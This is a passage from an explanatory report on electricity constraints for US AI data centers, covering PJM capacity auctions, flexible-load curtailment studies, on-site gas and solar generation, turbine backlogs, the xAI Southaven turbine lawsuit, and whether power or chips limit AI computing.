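The ninefold jump to $269.92 partly reflects a stricter accreditation method that PJM introduced in the same auction. Sellers offered more installed capacity than the year before, partly because the Virginia utility Dominion's territory had rejoined the auction, but the accredited share of that capacity fell from 97 percent to 79 percent. For an owner with average plants, daily revenue per installed megawatt rose from about $28 to about $214, or nearly eightfold, so most of the increase remains after adjusting for the new method. The secured margin had fallen from 2.7 percentage points above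 its target to 0.7, and a small loss of surplus can raise the price sharply when nobody can build a plant in time for the delivery year.

Demand kept growing faster than supply. According to PJM, the auction for 2026/27 attracted nearly 2,700 MW of new generation and upgrades to existing plants, while the forecast peak rose by more than 5,400 MW. PJM still met its target that year. It then fell about 6,500 MW short for 2027/28, its first shortfall since the auctions began in 2007, and 6,831 MW short for 2028/29. A shortfall means PJM would have to operate with smaller reserves and more risk (PJM, 2026), but it doesn't make blackouts certain.

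The last three prices are a poor measure of how scarce capacity has become, because all three are at a cap that PJM agreed with state governors and federal regulators. In PJM's simulations of the same auctions without the cap, the price across most of its territory was $389 for 2026/27, $530 for 2027/28 and $555 for 2028/29. The official price fell by 2.5 percent in the latest auction, while the simulated price rose by 5 percent.

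Removing the cap would have done little to fill the gap for 2028/29. In PJM's simulation, the higher price brings in only 77 MW more, at an added cost of $13.3 billion. Even if PJM had accepted every offer, it would have been more than 5,000 MW short. It held the auction about 23 months before the delivery year, instead of the usual three years or more, which left little time to build anything. However, the simulation uses the offers that sellers made under the cap, and PJM acknowledges that a cap can discourage investment, so a higher price might bring more plants in the 2030s.

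PJM has therefore proposed a separate purchase of up to 6,831 MW of new capacity, under contracts of up to 15 years. The average price could reach $555 per megawatt-day, almost exactly the price the uncapped auction would have produced. National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* reports that FERC accepted the plan in September 2026 but suspended it until February 28, 2027. The main unresolved issue is how to divide the cost among local utility areas.

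Even these prices are unlikely to deter an AI company. At $325, the 470 MW of accredited capacity behind a 500 MW data center costs about $56 million a year:

470 × $325 × 365 ≈ $56 million

Interest on an unused building of that size would cost six or seven times as much. Households and other businesses in the region gain nothing from the data center opening earlier, but they also pay the higher capacity price unless their suppliers own power plants or have long-term contracts.

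### The Duke estimate of room for flexible customers

Norris and colleagues estimated how much new demand the United States could add without raising its peaks if the new customers accepted curtailment. They studied 22 balancing authorities, organizations that match supply and demand in their areas and together serve 95 percent of US peak demand. They assumed that each local system could serve no more in summer or winter than the highest demand recorded in that season from 2016 to 2024. They then added a constant new load to every hour of those nine years and counted any demand above the seasonal limit as curtailed. They adjusted the size of the new load until average yearly curtailment matched a chosen share of the energy the load could have used.

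| Energy curtailed (%) | New load (GW) | Equivalent hours at full load | Hours with any cut | Average length of a cut (hours) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 | 76 | 22 | 85 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 98 | 44 | 177 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 126 | 88 | 366 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 215 | 438 | 1,848 | 4.5 |

The 22 hours in the first row are 0.25 percent of the 8,760 hours in a year. The cuts are spread over 85 hours because most are partial, as in the invented region above. In an average curtailed hour, customers would give up about a quarter of their power (22 divided by 85). Interruptions would last 1.7 hours on average, so there would be about 50 a year, most of them in the season when the local grid is under the most strain. Summer would account for 92 percent of the curtailment in Arizona Public Service's area, as would winter in California's main grid.

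As more flexible customers connect, the energy they must give up grows much faster than their load. Increasing flexible load from 76 to 126 GW, or by two-thirds, requires almost seven times as much curtailed energy. If the first 76 GW of customers kept their original terms, the next 50 GW would have to give up about 2.1 percent of their energy. If all customers shared the cuts equally, each new connection would make service worse for the earlier ones. A company that accepts a flexible connection therefore has good reason to insist on a contractual limit on the hours or energy it can lose.

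The regional results are also small compared with the growth planners expect. PJM could add 13.3 GW at 0.25 percent curtailment and 23.6 GW at 1 percent, but it forecasts that data centers will add 30 GW to peak demand between 2024 and 2030. Texas could add 6.5 and 14.7 GW at the same curtailment levels, and a small fraction of the 474 GW of requests there would use up that capacity. Norris and colleagues warn against concluding that the country can do without new plants and lines. Flexibility could still postpone some of that construction and let customers connect earlier, which is valuable to a company waiting for power.

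### Limits that the Duke calculation leaves out

The calculation treats each balancing authority as a single pool of electricity, without lines or substations, so it can't show whether a region with several gigawatts to spare could deliver 500 MW to a particular site. If the local network has room for only 300 MW, a 500 MW data center would have to cut back whenever that network is full, even if demand elsewhere in the region is low. Those hours would add to the 85 hours already counted, and in a crowded place such as northern Virginia there could be more than 85 of them.

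Curtailment also varies around the average from year to year, and a mild summer might require almost none while an extreme one requires several times the average. Heat and cold often affect several neighboring grids at once, so a company that planned to move its computing to a neighboring grid may find the same shortage there. Norris and colleagues look only at demand, but a shortage can also occur because power plants aren't running. PJM had such a shortage in October 2026, when unusually warm weather coincided with planned maintenance. According to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*, PJM issued an alert and recalled plants from maintenance, and the Department of Energy issued an emergency order that let PJM call on customers' backup generators as a last resort. The Duke method applies the summer limit to October, so it would probably have counted few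 or none of those hours as requiring curtailment.

The estimate may be too low in one respect. Norris and colleagues used record peaks as limits, but utilities hold reserves above those peaks, so the systems of that period could probably have served more demand. This argument is weaker for PJM now because it has missed its reserve target in two consecutive auctions, and customers connected since 2024 already use some of the spare capacity the study estimated.

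### A model with transmission lines

In *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026) modeled the power lines that the Duke calculation omits. Hosting capacity is the amount of new demand that a network can accept without reinforcement. They placed three data centers on a standard test network with 118 connection points and 186 lines, then calculated the largest total data center capacity that the network could supply in every hour of a year. The sites had to finish all the work that arrived, and larger sites received more work.

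They assumed that 40 percent of the computing had to run immediately at its original site. Another 40 percent was users' requests, which also had to run immediately but could move to either of the other sites. The last 20 percent was batch work, such as training, which could wait up to six hours.

With no flexibility, the network could host 4,635 MW of data centers. Delaying batch work raised this to 5,621 MW, a gain of 21 percent, while moving requests between sites raised it by only 5 percent, to 4,884 MW. Moving requests helped less because they can go only to a site with spare transmission in the same hour, while delayed work can wait until transmission is available. Using both methods raised the total to 6,232 MW, a gain of 34 percent. This gain is 362 MW larger than the sum of the two separate gains, because a site that has delayed some of its batch work has room to take requests from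 elsewhere.

The 34 percent is closer to an upper bound than a forecast. Wu and colleagues schedule the whole year with perfect knowledge of demand and weather, and leave uncertainty to later work. They keep every line within its rating but don't test what happens when one fails, although utilities must leave room for that before approving a connection. The extra capacity comes from running important lines close to their limits for more of the year, and a failure on those lines would do the most harm. They also assume that operators can switch off servers that have no work. An idle server in the model draws 1.3 kilowatts and a busy one 1.9, so leaving a server on without work saves less than a third of its power. The result also depends on the mix of work. A campus used only for training might be able to delay far more than 20 percent of its computing, and one used to answer users' questions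 far less.

### What working data centers have done

Field measurements of data centers cutting their load are much rarer than modeling studies. Norris and colleagues cite 2012 field studies by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which found that data centers could typically cut their load by 10 percent within 6 to 15 minutes, some without affecting their service. In the Duke results for 0.25 percent curtailment, a 10 percent cut would be enough in only 24 of the 85 hours. A 25 percent cut would be enough in 50 hours, and a 50 percent cut would be enough in 73. In the remaining 12 hours, the new customers would have to cut their load by more than half.

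Cryptocurrency miners have made much deeper cuts. One company in Texas has at times reduced its load by 95 percent during peak demand, and in one month it earned more from demand response than from mining Bitcoin. This shows that large computing sites can respond to the grid, but AI companies have less freedom to do so than miners, who can stop their machines at almost any moment without letting down a customer or interrupting a long calculation.

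Google's experience is more relevant. Its data centers have postponed non-urgent computing when grids were strained in Oregon, Nebraska, the southeastern United States, Europe and Taiwan. The startup Emerald AI is developing software to make large cuts in power use while keeping service acceptable for users. Norris and colleagues give no measured reduction for either company, so we can't tell from these examples whether a large AI site could make the deepest cuts in their results. In October 2024, EPRI began a demonstration program with technology companies and utilities to find out how flexibly data centers can use power.

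AI training is probably the easiest work to interrupt, since no user is waiting for an answer. At 50 interruptions a year, a 100-day training run would be interrupted about 14 times on average, and more if it fell in the peak season. Answering users' requests is harder to delay, and EPRI attributes about 60 percent of an AI model's yearly energy use to it and 30 percent to training. Operators can also slow their processors or briefly reduce cooling. Operators with batteries or generators can draw less power from the grid without reducing computing, and the Duke study counts this as curtailment too.

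Data center companies were reluctant to join demand-response programs long before the AI boom. Many have promised their customers near-constant service and face penalties if they fail to provide it. A landlord that rents space to several companies would have to agree with each tenant on who cuts back and who receives the payment. The payments have usually been too small to cover the cost and the lost business, and programs that let a utility control the equipment directly can put service at risk.

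Earlier access to power is worth much more than those payments. A site that gives up 0.25 percent of its energy each year would take 400 years to lose as much as it would by opening one year late. The comparison leaves out penalties and the time needed to restart interrupted work, but these would have to be enormous to reverse it. Companies have more reason to worry that the cuts will reach 2 percent instead of 0.25 percent, or that they will come when customers most need the service.

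### PJM's attempt to offer curtailable service

PJM tried to make flexibility a condition of faster connection. It published the idea, called "Connect and Manage", in January 2026, and its board announced a fuller package on July 27. According to T&D World, one part of the package, the Interim Resource Adequacy Service, could let a large customer connect without bringing matching new generation if it agreed to have its power curtailed in the lead-up to a grid emergency.

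The case for this plan is that new data centers account for most of the expected growth in demand, and PJM cannot buy enough capacity to cover it. Without such a rule, households and businesses that were already connected would share the risk of blackouts. The objection is that an old factory and a new data center that each draw 500 MW at the peak put the same strain on the grid, regardless of when they connected. Some companies would also have had no real choice, because the region lacks generation that can be ready in time. FERC accepted part of this objection on October 9, when it rejected the plan as apparently discriminatory and as an intrusion on state authority.

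FERC commissioner David Rosner wants states to write their own rules for cutting off data centers first, but would use those rules only once voluntary demand response has run out, Fox 32 Chicago reports. Song and colleagues compare nine grid operators and find that six, including those in Britain, France, Ireland and Texas, already offer connections with limited guarantees or curtailment agreements. PJM and the operators in Denmark and Tokyo were still planning or discussing theirs. Texas law also provides for compulsory disconnection in emergencies.

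PJM returned to the subject in November 2026, when several grid operators sent FERC proposals that dealt with flexible demand (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). PJM's filing would add three kinds of transmission service from March 16, 2027, The Vanguard USA reports. One is interim, and another is "non-firm", meaning the operator doesn't guarantee it at all times. This approach is probably safer legally than the rejected plan. It could help a data center whose local lines are full only at the peak. It would reduce PJM's shortage of generation only if PJM could also leave these customers out of the peak demand for which it buys capacity.

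## New power plants, on the grid and on site

Flexible demand gets more use out of existing power plants, but a region like PJM, which has missed its capacity target in two consecutive auctions, also needs new ones. A data center developer can wait for other companies to build plants and connect them to the grid, or install generators on its own land. On-site generation avoids much of the interconnection process, but the local utility then knows less about the site.

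The US grid is gaining dependable capacity slowly. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) forecast that less than 10 GW of gas plants will open in each of 2026 and 2027, because too few are in an advanced stage of construction. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of AI infrastructure. They expect all new plants together to add about 15 GW of accredited capacity a year, even though developers will install more than 20 GW each of solar farms and batteries in that time. Solar farms add little dependable capacity at peak demand, and each additional battery adds less as their number grows. A four-hour battery can cover a four-hour shortage, but once the grid has enough of them, the remaining danger comes from longer shortages.

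Many planned plants never open, even with permission to connect to the grid. In PJM, projects totaling about 24 GW have been canceled since 2020 despite signed connection agreements, including 13.5 GW of gas. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues mainly blame denied permits, late equipment and failed financing, none of which faster grid studies would have solved.

### What each source offers

A combined-cycle plant burns gas in a turbine, then uses the exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine, which gets the most electricity out of the gas. In the interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel assumes a construction cost of $1,500 per kilowatt. These plants are the slowest gas plants to build. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that they take four to six years from planning to operation in some regions, partly because the wait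 for a turbine has grown from about 18 months to three or four years.

Simple-cycle plants leave out the steam stage, and the smaller ones often use turbines adapted from jet engines. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) gives 18 to 24 months from order to operation for small simple-cycle turbines and 36 to 48 months for large combined-cycle ones. It also cites a few cases in which turbines adapted from jet engines cost over 50 percent more than combined-cycle plants.

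Developers are also buying piston engines and fuel cells. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Patel says about ten companies make suitable engines. The cloud company Nebius is using ship engines to power a Microsoft data center in New Jersey. Patel thinks AI companies can afford up to $3,500 per kilowatt for such alternatives.

Solar farms with batteries need no fuel, but they must be very large to run a data center through the night and several cloudy days. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a West Texas site could supply itself this way for 27 cents per kilowatt-hour. The paper's figures imply a lifetime cost of about $19,000 per kilowatt of the site's peak demand, including maintenance and replacement batteries.

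| Source | Time to first power | Cost per kilowatt | Reliability on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle turbines | 3–6 years | About $1,500, plus fuel | Steady, but losing one large unit removes much of the supply |
| Small and aircraft-derived turbines | 1.5–2 years | Sometimes over $2,250, plus fuel | Steady with a few spare units |
| Piston engines, fuel cells | Buyers in mid-2026 were requesting 2027–28 | Up to $3,500, plus fuel | Steady, and each unit is a small part of the total |
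| Solar with batteries | About 2 years | About $19,000 over its lifetime, no fuel | Depends on the longest cloudy spell |

Nuclear plants run steadily but can do little for a company that needs power by 2028. Newkirk and colleagues note that the number of idle reactors available to restart is limited. According to earlier research they cite, supply chains for small modular reactors are unlikely to mature in time for near-term AI demand. Amazon has instead contracted for 1,200 MW beside Comanche Peak, a working nuclear plant in Texas, and expects to reach the full amount by 2032. Because that plant already supplied the grid, the deal adds no generation, and Texas may need other plants to replace the power Amazon takes.

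A site without a grid connection also has to keep its power supply reliable by itself. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, a well-designed substation keeps power available 99.99 to 99.9 percent of the time, or all but about 53 minutes to 9 hours a year. Backup generators and batteries can reduce the interruptions to about five minutes a year. Matching this with on-site plants alone would take so many spare units that few companies could justify the cost.

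AI companies, however, have begun to accept less reliable power. Many of the data centers that Meta builds for itself aim for only 99 percent uptime, which allows up to 88 hours of interruption a year, and have no backup generators. That saves roughly $1 million per megawatt. A company that accepts 99 percent uptime can use many more kinds of power supply than a bank or hospital can.

### Turbine output and order books

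GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries hold about 85 percent of the gas turbine market. Epoch AI collected their expansion plans in December 2025. GE Vernova planned to produce 20 GW a year by 2026 and 24 GW by 2028. Siemens Energy planned to go from 17 GW in 2024 to 22 GW a year between 2025 and 2027, and to more than 30 GW by 2028. Mitsubishi said it would double production over two years but gave no figure in gigawatts.

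Orders have grown faster than production. GE Vernova (2026) reported that its turbine orders and reservations rose from 100 to 116 GW in the second quarter of 2026. By July it was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. In October it raised its forecast for the end of the year to at least 130 GW, as dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Stromhunger* (2026) reports. Even at its planned 2028 rate, the company would need more than five years to build that much:

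130 GW ÷ 24 GW a year ≈ 5.4 years

GE Vernova also expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50 percent higher in 2026 than in 2025, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). A developer's budget of $1,500 per kilowatt for a combined-cycle plant may therefore be out of date, although the turbine is only part of the cost.

These orders come from all over the world, and data center operators make up only about 20 percent of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas equipment customers. An AI company may be able to avoid the wait by buying from investors who, according to Patel, reserved turbines between 2023 and 2025 and now resell them at a premium. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that many more turbines have become available for resale, and warn that new orders may be near a peak. Some of this demand probably comes from buyers with no firm project,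 as in the Texas connection queue.

Turbine shortages have also led companies to use other equipment. When the interviewer mentioned Elon Musk's complaint that lead times for one turbine blade ran past 2030, Patel replied that there were many other, less efficient ways to make electricity. He counts more than 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has begun making turbine blades itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. The backlog therefore limits large, efficient plants more than it limits the total power AI companies can get.

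### Why companies pay more for speed

Suppose a developer can get on-site power for $3,500 per kilowatt or wait for a grid supplied by new plants that cost $1,500. For one gigawatt, the faster choice costs an extra $2 billion:

($3,500 − $1,500) × 1,000,000 kW = $2 billion

In the Patel interview, the yearly rent for a gigawatt of AI computing is $10 billion to $13 billion. The extra $2 billion therefore equals about two months of rent:

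$2 billion ÷ $13 billion × 12 ≈ 1.8 months

$2 billion ÷ $10 billion × 12 = 2.4 months

If the grid connection would take a year longer than the on-site plant, the developer seems to come out far ahead. But the sum leaves out several costs. Patel measures computing by IT power, and a gigawatt of servers needs perhaps 1.25 GW for the whole site. An isolated site also needs spare generators. With 30 percent more capacity for spares, the on-site plant costs about $5.7 billion:

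1.25 × 1.30 × $3.5 billion ≈ $5.7 billion

The grid's new plants cost about $1.9 billion for the same site, so the difference rises to $3.8 billion, or roughly four months of rent. (This leaves out the reserves that the grid has to keep as well.)

Fuel is another large expense. According to Newkirk and colleagues, each extra dollar per million British thermal units of gas adds about 1.16 cents per kilowatt-hour to the cost of electricity from a simple-cycle plant. At $7.70, their price for eastern Colorado, fuel costs about 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, or nearly $800 million for a gigawatt running all year. Grid customers also pay for fuel through their bills, but a combined-cycle plant burns less of it per kilowatt-hour.

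The comparison with gross rent also overstates the usual cost of delay. A company that already has GPUs in a warehouse loses most of their rent while it waits for power, but a company that hasn't bought them yet loses only the profit it would have made. Patel estimates that an H100, an older NVIDIA GPU, costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, and says that it rents for as much as $2.40 under some recent contracts. At that margin, the $3.8 billion equals 8 to 11 months of profit. Paying for speed would still make sense if the grid connection took two years longer, but probably not if it took six months longer.

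### Off-grid supply across the United States

Newkirk and colleagues made a similar comparison for 4,317 locations in the continental United States. They modeled a training site with 100,000 H100s and a maximum demand of about 131 MW. For each location, they designed the cheapest solar-and-battery system and the cheapest gas plant with diesel backup that could each meet full demand in at least 99 percent of hours. They then compared both with a grid connection.

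They also tested two kinds of solar system, one that distributes alternating current and one that distributes direct current. Panels, batteries and chips all use direct current, so the second kind avoids converting it to alternating current and back. In the model, this saves an average of 18 percent, or 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. But some of the necessary protective equipment is not yet on the market, so the first sites might save less.

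The grid is usually the cheapest source of power, leaving aside the value of getting power sooner. Grid power costs 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in Houston, while direct-current solar in West Texas costs 27 cents. Gas power gets cheaper as plants get larger. In eastern Colorado, it costs about the same as solar for a site of around 30 MW and less for bigger sites. The cost of solar depends mostly on the longest stretch of bad weather, because the batteries have to last through it. Solar power costs 21 cents at a dry site in Colorado and 61 cents at a foggy one in northern California, even though the two get almost the same sunlight over a year.

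The researchers then added the value of computing lost before each site opens. They assumed that solar takes two years, gas four, and the grid two and a half to five, depending on the state. They valued every lost GPU-hour at $2.40, so a year of delay costs about $2.1 billion:

100,000 × 8,760 × $2.40 ≈ $2.1 billion

Their figures imply that powering the West Texas site with solar instead of grid electricity at Houston's price would cost about $2 billion more over its lifetime, in present value. Opening a year earlier would roughly cover the difference. This is why the grid is still the better option in East Texas, where power is cheap and the assumed wait is three years, but not in most places with longer waits.

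| Cheapest option after counting delay | Gas takes 4 years (% of locations) | Gas takes 3 years (% of locations) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Direct-current solar with batteries | 85 | 56 |
| Gas turbines | Near 0 | 35 |
| Grid connection | 15 | 9 |

Gas plants would be the best choice in about a third of the country if they could be delivered one year sooner. The results also depend heavily on the value of a GPU-hour. At the median location, solar beats the grid only if a GPU-hour is worth more than $1.61. On Patel's figures, a company that delays buying its GPUs loses about $1 of profit per GPU-hour, and at that value the grid would beat solar in more than half the locations. But frontier AI companies may value their computing well above the market rental price, which would favor solar.

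The assumed waits for a grid connection are also uncertain. Newkirk and colleagues based them on how long power plants wait to connect, because data on large loads are poor. The longest wait they assume is five years, while Song and colleagues report seven years for data centers in Virginia. Newkirk and colleagues also assume that buying land causes no delay, although Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of solar panels needs about 30 square kilometers.

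AI companies have so far mostly chosen gas. As of December 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned gigawatt-scale data center that would run mainly on solar power. The land required and the lack of experience with such large systems probably explain part of this. Another reason may be the availability of piston engines and fuel cells, which developers are buying because they arrive sooner than large turbines. Newkirk and colleagues left these out, so their study can't show that solar is the cheapest fast option, but it does make a good case for treating delay as a cost of power.

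### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, which opened its first Memphis data center with far more turbine power than grid power, shows both how fast on-site generation can be and how it can get a company into legal trouble. The company ran up to 35 turbines there that the NAACP, a civil rights organization, said lacked permits. It later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

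To power Colossus 2, its second Memphis data center, xAI put turbines about a mile away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company in July 2025 that it would not need air permits. According to Stan (2026), *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, the regulator considered the turbines mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay less than 12 months. The federal Environmental Protection Agency took the opposite position in January 2026, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

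The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets private groups sue alleged polluters. The NAACP says the company installed the turbines between August and December 2025, and that by April there were at least 27, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW. It estimates that the turbines could emit 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog. The number of turbines has since grown to 69, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

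In June, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, calling the data center a matter of "paramount national security" because the military uses xAI's models. Judge Debra Brown refused on October 19. On October 30, she also refused xAI's request for dismissal, ruling that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's air rules. She has not yet decided whether the company is liable or whether to grant the preliminary injunction the NAACP wants (The Vanguard USA, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*). On November 30, the federal government asked for permission to appeal the October 19 ruling (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*).

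Mississippi's regulator hasn't changed its position. It told reporters that it isn't bound by the October 30 order because it isn't a party to the case, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. It has let the company keep some temporary turbines for another five months because the permanent ones are late. The company received a permit in March 2026 for 41 turbines at a permanent 1.2 GW plant, and says it will remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027 as it moves to that plant, TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* reports.

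The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the original 27 turbines as one continuing violation, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion a year:

27 × $124,426 × 365 ≈ $1.2 billion

A court could impose much less. At the rents in the Patel interview, 495 MW could support computing worth up to $5 billion to $6.4 billion a year. Fines alone might not persuade a company to wait for a permit, so an injunction is probably the greater threat to xAI. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *Court Rejects Government’s Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits* (2026), expects the legal questions to matter in other data center lawsuits. If more courts agree with Brown, developers will have to include the time it takes to get an air permit when they estimate how soon trailer-mounted turbines can provide power.

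### How much on-site power is coming

The title of SemiAnalysis's June 2026 forecast raises the prospect of more than 40 GW of US data centers with on-site power by 2028, and the firm expects such sites to make up well over half of the new capacity from that year on. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells the models behind the forecast to investors and companies in the industry. Patel's similar predictions are not independent support, because he co-wrote the report.

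Capacity in operation is much smaller. The grid still serves most US data center demand, according to the same report. If all 69 temporary turbines at Southaven are about as large as the first 27, they total nearly 1.3 GW, and reaching 40 GW would take about thirty plants of that size. Planned capacity can also be misleading. The developer Crusoe has applied for an air permit covering up to 933 MW of gas generation at its Goodnight campus in Texas, but SemiAnalysis expects only about 665 MW of turbines there.

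The forecast depends on equally large growth in demand. SemiAnalysis expects US data centers to add 21 GW in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. Epoch AI uses 100 GW as an aggressive estimate of total US AI power demand in 2030. If Epoch's estimate is closer, developers will need far less on-site generation, because the grid can meet more of the growth.

*A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026) reports an even larger figure from the insurance broker Howden, which estimates that data centers would need about 110 GW of off-grid power in 2030 to keep their share of US grid capacity at 5 percent. Howden considers it unlikely that data centers will reach that much off-grid power.

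Many sites will combine on-site power with a grid connection. Texas has created a category for data centers that bring new generators and accept a firm limit on how much power they draw from the grid. A site that needs 1,000 MW might draw no more than 100 MW from the grid and generate the rest. It can start with the 100 MW and add computers as its generators arrive. SemiAnalysis expects most on-site plants to be a temporary supply until the grid connection is ready, although Meta has designed one Ohio campus never to connect to the PJM grid. A forecast of on-site capacity in 2028 therefore includes many plants that may later become backup or move elsewhere.

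### What can slow on-site plants

A gas plant needs a pipeline with enough spare capacity. A gigawatt of simple-cycle plants running all day burns roughly 270 million cubic feet of gas, based on the fuel use that Newkirk and colleagues give. Patel thinks xAI chose its Memphis site partly because a gas line was already there. A developer who has to wait for a new pipeline may lose much of the time saved by avoiding the grid.

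GPU demand can swing within milliseconds during training, and these swings are also harder to handle on a small power system. The site in the Newkirk study has 12,500 servers with eight GPUs each. If every server's demand rose by 2 kW at once, the total would jump by 25 MW, nearly a fifth of the site's maximum. On a large grid, many other generators and customers help absorb such a change. An isolated plant needs batteries or other equipment that responds almost instantly. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that smoothing all the power supplied to the servers would raise electricity costs by about 6 percent. That is a modest expense for an AI company, but the smoothing equipment has to work from the first day.

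Generators also need regular maintenance, and companies must find people to build and run them. About 5,000 people worked on the 1.2 GW data center that Crusoe is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, according to the Patel interview. Building 100 GW with the same number of workers per gigawatt would take more than 400,000 people, while the United States has about 800,000 electricians. Patel calls labor a "humongous constraint" and expects companies to ease it by assembling more of each data center in factories, many of them in Asia.

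Local opposition can stop a project whether or not it uses the grid. Arshad reports that voters rejected data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on November 3, 2026. People who object to higher electricity bills might prefer a data center with its own power plant, but neighbors in places like Southaven have to live with the exhaust and noise.

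## Whether power, chips or memory sets the limit

On-site generators and flexible contracts let some companies get power years before the grid could otherwise supply it, so a long wait for the grid doesn't prove that electricity limits AI computing as a whole. The best test of whether power is the limit would be to give a company another 100 MW of powered buildings and see whether it soon ran more accelerators. Nobody runs such experiments, so analysts infer the answer from idle chips, empty data halls, rising prices and late data center openings.

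### What counts as evidence

Chips that sit in a warehouse because no building can power them are the most direct sign that power limits their owner. But any company that buys chips in bulk has some waiting at any moment. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, reports that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or about 2.25 million a year. If each chip took 30 days to get from the delivery dock to a working server, about 185,000 would always be waiting:

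30 × 86,400 seconds ÷ 14 seconds ≈ 185,000

Those chips would require about 650 MW if each needed 3,500 watts of site power, as a Blackwell Ultra does. Amazon also installs chips of its own design, which may need less. Amazon could have a stock that size even if it had all the power it wanted, so the stock alone does not prove a power shortage. Some delays also come from the chips themselves. According to Patel, operators have to pull out about 15 percent of the Blackwell GPUs they install, sometimes just to plug them back in, and some cloud companies take six months to get new GPUs running.

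The absence of idle chips is also weak evidence that power is not the limit. A company that expects a grid connection in 2028 will order its chips for delivery in 2028, so none will sit idle even though power determined the date.

Counting powered halls that have no chips in them can miss a chip shortage, because companies rarely leave such halls empty for long. Google prefers the AI chips it designs itself, called TPUs, but Patel says it can't get enough of them made to fill its data centers. It installs NVIDIA's GPUs instead. An observer would also need to check whether an empty building has power, since the ones in Santa Clara stood unused for lack of it.

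PJM's capacity price, gas turbine prices and memory prices have all risen, which shows that buyers want more of each than sellers can supply at the old price. Rising prices therefore don't single out one input as the limit. Looking at prices also misses shortages where suppliers ration by contract instead. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, was sold out when Patel spoke in March 2026 but had not been raising its prices.

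GPU rental prices are more informative. Patel explains that the rent for an older H100 should have fallen from about $2 an hour in 2024 to about $1 in 2026 if buyers could get as many of the newer Blackwells as they wanted. Instead, some AI companies signed contracts at up to $2.40, which is good evidence that working AI computing is scarce. But the rent also covers a building and electricity, so it doesn't reveal whether chips, buildings or electricity are limiting supply.

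The best way to find what limits a single project is to see which delay moves its opening date. If the building will be ready in 24 months, the chips in 18 and the grid connection in 36, the site opens in month 36. With a faster grid connection, it could open in month 24 at the earliest, when the building is ready. Power therefore delays this project by 12 months, even though the developer waits 36 months for it. Adding up such delays would overstate the national effect, because a company that can't get power in Virginia may put the same chips in Texas. Local power shortages limit global computing only when companies can't find other places to build.

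It also matters whether a shortage causes a delay or a ceiling. The record for IT power at a single site has been growing 2.3-fold a year. If every leading site opened six months late, the record on any given date would be about a third lower:

1 − 1 ÷ √2.3 ≈ 0.34

A six-month delay would put the industry's growth six months behind but leave its rate unchanged. Such a delay matters a lot to a company racing its competitors. A ceiling, by contrast, limits how much the industry can add each year, such as the output of a factory that nobody can expand in time.

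### From chip packaging to powered buildings, 2023 to 2025

In 2023, AI companies were mainly short of NVIDIA's H100 chips. One cause was limited capacity for CoWoS, the process TSMC uses to join a processor to its high-bandwidth memory in a single package. Patel counts this among the earlier bottlenecks, and it eased fairly quickly because packaging is much simpler than making the chips. Chip manufacturers could also shift some capacity from phones and personal computers to AI, so supply grew faster than new factories alone would have allowed.

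As chips became easier to get, more people began to worry about power. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about a race to build AI as capable as people. Epoch AI lists it among the places where readers encountered the argument that the United States builds power too slowly to stay ahead. *Situational Awareness* was a forecast, so it isn't evidence that power was already the limit in 2024.

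By 2025, companies and researchers were saying that electricity was already in short supply. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from a Washington research institute that OpenAI helped fund, argued that the largest cloud companies couldn't get enough electricity for the chips they already had. In November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it could not plug in.

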